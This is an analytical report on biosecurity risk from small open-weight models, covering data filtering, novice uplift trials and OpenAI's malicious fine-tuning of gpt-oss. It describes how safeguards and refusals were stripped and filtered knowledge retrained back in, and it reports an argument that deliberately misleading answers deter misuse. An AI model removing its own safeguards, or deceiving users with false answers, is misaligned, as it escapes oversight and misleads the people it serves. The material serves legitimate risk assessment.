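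Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. They measured a model's remaining knowledge of a removed subject by finding how far through training an ordinary model reached the same level. When only half the documents had labels, the filtered models matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, so filtering had removed rather little. The modular approach reduced this to 60%. A developer could keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the weights without the sensitive modules.

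The main difficulty in assessing a particular small model is that outsiders seldom know how its developer filtered the training data. Several companies, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, have said that they removed some hazardous material. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

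### Does resistance grow with model size?

Filtering makes more difference to larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They compared ordinary document filtering with a finer method that removes individual words and phrases about medicine and keeps the rest of the document. To measure the effect, they calculated a slowdown:

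$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C}{C_0}.$$

Here $C$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, and $C_0$ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for the finer method. These numbers are so large partly because models improve slowly as computation increases, so a moderate gap in performance corresponds to a huge gap in computation. Still, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their answers to open questions about health were often repetitive nonsense or fluent statements that were entirely false, and the fluent ones could mislead a user who can't check them.

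Roland and colleagues found that filtering had a greater effect as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning language in general, which it can do from other text. In their view, only a larger model also learns the details of the subject, so only it loses much when those details are missing. The protein models followed the same pattern. As they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and 0.071 in the filtered ones. Maiwald and colleagues found no significant effect of filtering on this task below 650 million parameters.

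This fits the earlier finding by Gu and colleagues that small models may learn almost nothing about a subject that is rare in their training data. Leaving a subject out on purpose makes little difference to a model that would hardly have learned it anyway.

Researchers disagree about whether larger filtered models are harder to retrain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models. Roland and colleagues retrained models of every size on the same half a million tokens about a removed subject. The larger models recovered less of the knowledge, but their retraining text was also smaller in proportion to their original training data. Roland and colleagues expect that retraining on far more text would restore part of the knowledge.

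Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of unit, as the figures from Glarou and Jaggi show. Undoing ordinary filtering took 0.13 million tokens in their 113-million-parameter model and 0.10 million, about a quarter less, in their 1.03-billion-parameter model. Each token takes roughly nine times as much computation in the larger model, so the total computation rose about sevenfold. But the larger model had also been trained on about nine times as much text, so as a share of original training, the amount needed fell by a factor of about 12. The protein models were all trained on the same amount of text whatever their size, which makes a rising share much more likely.

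The computing bill for retraining a model rose with the model's size in both of these experiments. Recovery still cost less than $80 for a protein model with 3 billion parameters, and a small fraction of that for the smallest ones. If this pattern holds for dangerous knowledge in language models, the models that fit on ordinary computers will also be the cheapest to retrain.

Developers may be able to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi interrupted training at regular intervals to make their models worse at predicting the medical text that the filter had removed. At 1.03 billion parameters, undoing the combination took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning test. When the attack continued, the model eventually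 did no worse on medical questions than one trained with the finer kind of filtering.

The largest filtered language model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters. The small models with the most scientific knowledge have between 12 and 30 billion. Estimates of how filtering would affect them, and of how hard it would be to undo, are still extrapolations.

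## Does a knowledgeable model make a novice more capable?

A small model's missing facts matter only if a better-informed model would make a malicious novice more capable. In uplift studies, novices with leading models do much better at answering questions and completing design tasks at a computer than novices with only the internet. In the largest laboratory trial so far, however, the novices with models were no more likely to complete the laboratory work.

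### Tasks at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The study used eight sets of tasks, including SecureBio's virology test. Ten people without a science background worked through the question-based tests over two months, alternating between models and ordinary web search from task to task. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those using models could compare answers from several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all leading closed models of 2025.

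Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios:

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

Here $p_1$ is accuracy with models and $p_0$ is accuracy without them. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The table gives average scores on some of the tests, in percent. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

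| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 32.5 |
| DNA design task | 16.7 | 77.8 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – |

The models working alone often beat the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices using models. So even on a purely written test, the novices' answers fell well short of what the models could do.

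Long-Form Virology was the only test on which models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key research paper, and they suggest that this made the task more about reading than finding information. If so, a novice who already has the right document gains little from a model's stored facts. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this result is weak evidence.

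### Written plans

Writing an attack plan is closer to misuse than answering an exam question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 527 non-experts wrote hypothetical attack plans. Some used an unnamed frontier model that Amazon had not yet released, and others had only the internet. Most of the biology and chemistry participants had only a little college-level training. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

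The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model produced a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of earlier plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and Amazon says the model no longer exceeded the thresholds after further safety training. Biology showed the least uplift. In chemistry, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of cases, yet the researchers detected no technical improvement in the plans. Good instruction evidently doesn't guarantee a better plan, although a standard this strict could miss smaller gains. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions.

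Earlier planning studies also found little benefit from using a model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, an OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy from GPT-4. An exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference in viability between plans written with and without a model. The models used in both studies are now several generations old.

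### In the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, run at the research non-profit Active Site. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the developers' safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

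The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that can't reproduce by itself. Participants received goals but no protocols. They had a fully equipped laboratory and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table shows the percentage who succeeded, with the figures for individual tasks taken from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

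| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Using a micropipette | 78 | 82 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55 | 69 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18 | 16 |
| Virus production (core) | 12 | 18 |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 10 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core tasks. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models seriously hindering people or helping them considerably. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

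Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that models would raise completion from 12% to 27%, a factor of 2.25. That is just inside the interval for the core sequence, so the trial doesn't rule out the relative gain they expected. It does show that the work was much harder than they thought, since even a factor of 2.35 would raise the internet group's 6.6% completion rate only to about 16%.

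Models seem to have helped people get further through the work. The model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. More practice or time might have turned this partial progress into finished work, but the trial can't show whether it would have.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller pilot in which models looked more useful. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of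 the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

### Why test scores overstate practical help

Knowledge alone doesn't ensure success, partly because lab work also takes hands-on skill. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work conveys sterile technique, or the look of healthy cells, better than text does. Yet cell culture proved easier than the researchers had expected given its reliance on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the internet-only group managed it without AI.

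The trial also removed some barriers that a real attacker would face. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. A model's knowledge could help an attacker plan some of this work, but it can't supply the equipment.

Bad advice was another obstacle, and a later analysis suggests it was a large one. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a study by SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials for the DNA task. Only 12 of them succeeded, so poor manual skill looked like the main problem. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong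 pieces and another four used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded.

On this count, the success rate among people with a workable approach rises from 21% to 41%. It might be lower for the others, since choosing the right pieces may be a sign of ability. The two groups succeeded at the DNA task at similar rates, so the analysis doesn't show that the models left people worse off than the internet would have. It does show that experiments can fail for reasons other than poor hands-on skill.

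Participants already had the DNA sequences and could have worked out from them which pieces fitted together. The mistake is relevant to small models because participants mainly lacked sound analysis of the information they had, rather than an obscure fact that a larger model might have memorised. This supports the view that poor reasoning can limit a novice as much as missing knowledge.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what a novice has to do. Experts write the questions in precise technical language and include the relevant details, while a novice may not know which details matter or what to ask next. Four in ten people in Active Site's model group never uploaded an image to a model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that benchmarks built from published figures may also miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory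 work.

Even the leading models of late 2026 don't always use what they know. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real points in drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were drawn from what the laboratories had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed but failed to apply it. A laboratory's decision isn't always the only sensible one, so some of the unmet criteria may reflect reasonable disagreement. Still, an expert who saw the problem could have given such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't.

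### What a wrong answer costs

Someone who knows that they have no answer will probably keep looking. Someone with a confident wrong answer may stop looking and spend days acting on it. Suppose that following correct advice saves $g$ days, following wrong advice costs $c$ days, and the advice is correct with probability $p$. Following it saves time on average only if

$$p>\frac{c}{g+c}.$$

If a correct answer saves one day and a wrong one loses a week, the advice has to be right more than seven times in eight to save time on average. An expert who catches errors early loses less time to each one, so a less reliable model can still be worth using.

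Errors also build up over a long procedure. If ten steps each depend on a separate piece of advice, a model that is right 95% of the time gets all ten right about 60% of the time, and a model that is right 80% of the time does so about 11% of the time. Users can retry a step, but only if they can tell which one went wrong.

The trials offer some evidence that wrong answers waste effort. In Active Site's trial, models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Between the second week and the eighth, their belief that the models were helping fell, while people without models became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

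How much an error sets a user back depends on how soon they notice it. In early tests at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could use audio and video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. That mistake is confusing but obvious. An unsuitable piece of DNA, however, looks the same as the right one, so the user may not discover the problem until the experiment has failed.

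Zhang and colleagues argue that plausible but misleading answers often deter misuse better than refusals do. A determined user can easily recognise a refusal and will try another route, but a misleading answer can raise the user's confidence and send them in the wrong direction. They present this as an observation, and their study didn't randomly assign people to receive refusals or misleading answers.

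In the same study, when participants said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%. Both groups were badly overconfident, but access to strong models made people's confidence a somewhat better guide to their accuracy. About 83% of those with models tried to check what the models told them, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring to a model that is often wrong would presumably lower scores. Someone relying on one small offline model would also have fewer ways to check its answers than participants who could consult several leading ones.

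None of these results measures how much a small model's errors hinder a novice. A small model would plausibly mislead a novice more often than a large one would, and on some tasks it might be worse than no model. No trial has shown either, and a developer can't count on a model's mistakes to protect the public.

### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, practical barriers matter most and the facts a small model lacks make little difference. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes biology as closer to an apprenticeship, in which people learn by watching others and failing repeatedly under supervision. A University of Cambridge article on AI-enabled biological threats calls the move from design to real-world testing a significant "pinch point". Professional scientists seem to face a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports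 on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

If this reading is right, small models add little risk mainly because of the practical barriers rather than the models' size, and the risk will stay low only while those barriers remain.

On the other reading, models increasingly supply the troubleshooting help that novices used to need from an experienced colleague. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, partly because models can help users reason through protocols and substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back Active Site's participants and cope better with poorly written prompts. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. If they are right,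 the quality of a model's advice matters more than the 2025 result suggests, and a small model that still makes the old mistakes would help a novice much less than a large one that doesn't.

The evidence fits a position between the two. A model's knowledge and reasoning clearly help novices with work they can do at a computer, and the DNA task shows that laboratory projects include such work. Better advice on those steps should let more people reach the hands-on stage, where many would still fail. How many is unknown, because Rodriguez and colleagues describe an improvement in the models' answers, but not yet in what novices achieve with them.

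### Trials of open models

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the American developer Reflection, describes a trial in which ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Both are open-weight models, but neither is small. None of the participants had a science background or more than an undergraduate education. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus, with no help except from the model, and an expert graded the plans.

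Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Beam had scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of the 13 models that Reflection compared and well above the experts' 31%. A model can evidently do very well on questions about practical laboratory work even though most novices who use it for an afternoon produce nothing of value.

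Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support such a general claim because it had only 20 participants, no internet-only group, and no laboratory work. Refusals may also explain some of the zeros, since in a separate test Beam refused 63% of requests related to catastrophic biological harm. Someone who had removed those refusals might have got further.

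No published trial appears to have compared novices using a small open-weight model with novices using only the internet, so the usefulness of small models for misuse has to be inferred. The usual argument is that if leading models gave little help in the laboratory, a small model that knows less must give even less. This was reasonable for the small models of mid-2025, but it is weaker for those of late 2026, which reason much better. It also relies on a trial too small to rule out a substantial effect from the leading models themselves.

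A laboratory trial with a small model would take months, but researchers could answer part of the question without one. They could give small models the questions that Active Site's participants asked about the DNA task and count how often the advice was right. If a current small model gave sound advice on that task, its limited factual knowledge would be much less reassuring.

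## What did OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss find?

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained private versions of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible, one in biology and one in hacking. The company calls this malicious fine-tuning, and the results helped it decide to publish the weights. The biology training combined web browsing with specialist material, the two main substitutes for knowledge a model lacks. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the study, found that the biology version became much more forthcoming and somewhat more knowledgeable, but remained well below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Training for hacking barely changed the other version's scores.

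Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, whereas a determined attacker would modify the model.

### The imagined attacker

The study assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can run reinforcement learning at scale and collect specialist data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train a finished one much further. Wallace and colleagues add that some of their training material probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have, which makes their results more of an upper limit on what a novice could achieve alone.

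In the biology training, OpenAI wanted the model to stop refusing requests and to get better at biology by using a web browser well and practising on specialist material. Refusals almost disappeared and the model kept its scores on general science questions, but improving its ability in biology proved harder.

### The four biology tests

OpenAI measured the result with four of its own tests and compared the scores with those of scientists with relevant PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience.

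| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions about obscure practical know-how | 80% |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the process of creating a biological threat | About 20% |
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix a published protocol that contains an error | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% |

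These baselines are calculated differently. The 80% on Tacit Knowledge is a consensus score, which takes the answer that most experts chose for each question. A consensus score can be higher than nearly every individual's, and an expert at the 80th percentile, who outscored four-fifths of the others, got only 63%. The 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is an 80th-percentile score. For ProtocolQA, Wallace and colleagues describe 54% as the 80th-percentile score, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls it the consensus score and gives 42% for the median expert.

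For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, experts wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that weren't available online, then described how an experiment would turn out if someone carried out a step badly. A model can't have memorised these protocols and can't look them up, so the test comes closer than the others to measuring whether a model can diagnose a practical fault on its own.

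### What each stage of training added

The table shows gpt-oss's scores in percent as OpenAI added each part of the training, followed by those of the comparison models. OpenAI's o3, at the time one of the strongest closed models, had a browser and no longer refused. The three open models, all from Chinese developers, had neither a browser nor extra training, and the researchers got around their refusals.

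| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before tuning | 68.0 | 0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals ended | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Browser added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology training added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
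| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |

The tuned model and o3 scored about the same on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon Free Response, but o3 led by 11 points on ProtocolQA and by 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. The paper's text says the tuned model beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and trailed it on the other three tests, but the paper's chart shows o3 slightly ahead on Tacit Knowledge too. OpenAI's model card, which covers the final release version, also lists o3 as the best model on that test.

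Many of the smaller differences could be chance. If a model scores $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score of 28.2% has a standard error of about 4 points. The standard error on TroubleshootingBench, which has 52 questions, is about 6 points. Comparisons between two models on the same questions are more precise, because a hard question lowers both scores. Even so, the changes of 1 to 4 points between training stages on these two tests deserve little weight.

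Ending refusals accounts for the largest jump in the table, from 0 to 62.5 on Gryphon Free Response. The model learned almost nothing new, since it already had the knowledge but had been refusing to answer. OpenAI had removed hazardous biology documents from the training data, yet the model still scored about three times the approximate expert baseline once it answered. This shows that a model can have a good deal of knowledge about a hazardous subject even after its training data has been filtered. The score doesn't show that gpt-oss had three times as much knowledge as an expert, because another language model graded the answers against a detailed rubric, which probably favours long, thorough answers.

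Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. The browser helped most on Tacit Knowledge, where it raised the score by more than 8 points and narrowed the gap with o3 from about 10 points to 1.5. This is surprising because the test covers things that people seldom write down. Searching may have led the model to the right researchers' papers or helped it rule out some wrong options. Either way, a search tool could supply many of the facts that gpt-oss lacked on this test.

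The browser added about 3 points on ProtocolQA and 1 point on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI blocked some websites during these tests so that the model couldn't look up the original protocol. A real user would face no such block, so the ProtocolQA result may understate how much search helps with published methods. On TroubleshootingBench, there was nothing to find online, so the model had to work out the fault from general knowledge of how such experiments behave. Neither browsing nor the extra training made it much better at this.

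### Why the specialist training added so little

When the model had a browser, biology training raised its Tacit Knowledge score by only 0.3 points. The training added 4.6 points on Gryphon Free Response, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench, even though OpenAI had included practice at spotting protocol errors because early experiments showed this was the model's weakest skill.

The gains were small partly because reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach new facts. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss heavily with reinforcement learning before this study, so Wallace and colleagues didn't expect dramatic changes. The additional training taught the model little extra biology, but gpt-oss might have learned more from continued pretraining, which OpenAI didn't try.

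Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It is the most important one for the question of missing knowledge, because the documents that OpenAI had filtered out are the most likely source of whatever the model didn't know. The Deep Ignorance models were slow to relearn such material from papers in their original wording, but an attacker with a seven-figure budget could afford to have the documents rewritten in many forms.

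The researchers also used more computation at answer time by running the model many times on each Tacit Knowledge question and taking its most common answer, but the score didn't improve. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and its most likely wrong answer with probability $q$. With enough attempts, the most common answer is right if $p>q$ and wrong if $p<q$. Voting can therefore correct occasional slips, but it can't help with questions the model usually gets wrong. The result is what one would expect if most of the remaining errors came from facts the model didn't have.

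### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had limited the biology in gpt-oss's training data by reusing the filter for CBRN documents that it had built for GPT-4o and by cutting several biology datasets to about half their size. It had not cut these datasets for o4-mini, a closed model that scores about the same as gpt-oss on general tests such as GPQA and AIME. If the cut had mattered, o4-mini should have done better in biology, but the two models performed similarly on the biology tests after OpenAI removed o4-mini's refusals too.

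Wallace and colleagues conclude that limiting the data was not an easy way to improve safety. They also tentatively suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

The evidence for that suggestion is weak. Halving a dataset leaves many of its facts in place because other documents repeat them, and a model with 117 billion parameters has ample capacity for facts that appear less often. But some of the material that the CBRN filter removed may appear nowhere else in the training data. The comparison with o4-mini provides little evidence about that material, and the two models may differ in other ways that affect their knowledge of biology.

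The result may not carry over to small models either. Gu and colleagues found that smaller models need a subject to make up more of their training text before they learn it. Halving the biology data could therefore leave a large model's knowledge almost unchanged but remove most of what a small model knows about some subjects. OpenAI used the larger gpt-oss model for the comparison, so it didn't test this.

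### Comparison with models already available

SecureBio ran the tuned model on four of its own tests: the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (101 questions), two related tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, and World Class Biology (70 questions at the time). On average, the tuned model scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues estimated R1's score with browsing by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1.

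SecureBio's assessment also included design tasks and long conversations with the tuned model. According to OpenAI's model card, the model remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth" across the assessment. A model can evidently match a stronger one on question sets and still be less dependable on longer tasks.

The three open models in the main table matter most for marginal risk because anyone could already download them. Before tuning and without a browser, gpt-oss was behind Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA. It had a clear lead only on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do. In the ICLR 2026 conference version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues state that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

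OpenAI did not tune the rival models, so their scores underestimate what an attacker could get from them. This strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little, since even after tuning it was only about as good as the untuned rivals. But it also means the study doesn't establish how dangerous the best open models of the time already were. With the same tuning, one of them might have done better than gpt-oss.

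### What the study implies for the 20B model

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b at the same time but tuned only the larger model, reasonably choosing the more capable one. Any conclusion about the worst case for gpt-oss-20b is therefore an inference. This matters because only gpt-oss-20b counts as small. It has 20.9 billion parameters in total and runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory, while the larger model needs a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB.

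The model card gives ordinary benchmark scores for both, in percent, at the highest reasoning setting where the test has one.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult health conversations) | 30.0 | 10.8 |

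The 20B model is almost as good as the 120B model at competition mathematics but knows far fewer obscure facts. OpenAI attributes its lower GPQA score to its size and says that smaller models have less world knowledge and hallucinate more. On SimpleQA, the 20B model answered 91% of questions wrongly, compared with 78% for the 120B model. It answered about 7% correctly, so it declined to answer only about 2%. A novice who relied on it for obscure facts without a search tool would get many confident errors with almost no warning.

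A tuned 20B model would probably have done worse in biology than the tuned 120B model. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that removing safeguards increased dangerous capabilities more in the larger models.

It is difficult to say how much worse the 20B model would do than the 120B model. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools reduced its deficit from 4 points to less than 2. If a browser did the same on the Tacit Knowledge test, the smaller model could come close to the larger one. OpenAI also used 2.1 million H100-hours to train the 120B model and almost ten times fewer for the 20B model, so an attacker with a fixed budget could give the smaller model far more further training. The study therefore gives a rough upper limit for gpt-oss-20b under one kind of training, but doesn't measure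 how far below that limit the model falls.

### METR's review and the threshold for "High"

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods before the release. They were SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models. METR saw an early draft of the paper, along with a description of the training data and records of earlier tests on a tuned o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and classed six of them as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR counts eight, plus one that OpenAI partly addressed.

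Some of these changes affected the results. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added the training on finding errors in protocols after METR recommended training on tasks more like ProtocolQA.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations on further tests or better ways to draw out a model's abilities, limited to those it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but it reports that its conclusions did not change.

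METR was also not asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or about people who accidentally make a model more dangerous. Its example of an accident is a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. The company would have good data, skilled staff and no harmful intent, but its model might still help people with harmful intent who lacked both the data and the staff. For small models, this case could matter more than the attacker in OpenAI's study, because many more people could run the retrained model.

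METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. The High threshold for biology depends on help to novices, but none of the four tests measures this directly, and OpenAI has not published which scores would count as reaching the threshold. When METR asked, OpenAI first described a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models and safeguards. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

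OpenAI's verdict that the tuned gpt-oss was not High seems to have depended heavily on the model's weakness at finding errors. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using, all except ProtocolQA, and OpenAI still placed it below High. The tuned gpt-oss similarly did well on questions about biological threats but scored about half the expert baseline on ProtocolQA and well below it on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI received an outside recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but kept the test, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

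There is a good case for giving this skill so much weight, because a model that reliably caught unsuitable pieces of DNA before the experiment failed would have helped the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial more than one that could recite more facts. Those novices had access to o3 but showed no clear benefit in the laboratory, which is consistent with OpenAI's judgement of o3 but doesn't prove it.

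Less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology and chemistry. But OpenAI has not published a threshold for High, so nobody outside the company can tell how much better the tuned gpt-oss would have had to be for OpenAI to treat it as High too, or whether a given small model is close to that level.

### Replies to the study

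In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models but doubted that the tests ruled out High capability. He estimated about a 25% chance that the model would in retrospect fit OpenAI's description of High, and about a 35% chance that o3 would. These are personal estimates, not the results of a calculation. Because the threshold was secret, an informed reader could interpret the same scores differently from OpenAI.

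Greenblatt's main disagreement with OpenAI is that he considers the overall risk from models at this level of capability more important than whether gpt-oss is much better than its open rivals. Wallace and colleagues also warn that small advances can add up, but their conclusion relies more on the comparison with other open models than Greenblatt thinks it should. Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, but he tentatively supported it because he thought it would save more lives in the long run, partly by helping safety research.

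He also doubted that the data filtering had much effect. If OpenAI had removed most of the relevant virology, gpt-oss should have scored noticeably lower on SecureBio's virology test, and it didn't. He still gave a 40% chance that filtering had a large effect. A commenter on the post said OpenAI had shared too little about how it filtered the data and how much it removed for outsiders to draw firm conclusions.

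Other commenters thought that the tests made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. One argued that OpenAI had tuned the model to do well on benchmarks, that it ranked below some Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters on less familiar tests, and that it hallucinated too often to be of much use. Greenblatt found this plausible but noted that rival open models were probably tuned to benchmarks too. The high SimpleQA error rates in OpenAI's model card give some support to the complaint about hallucination. A commenter with laboratory experience objected that no written test measures manual skills, such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample. Both objections apply at least as strongly to the 20B model, which makes more errors.

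### Could a small open model reach "High"?

Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may one day reach High capability. They think safe releases would then require new methods, including ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and other threats.

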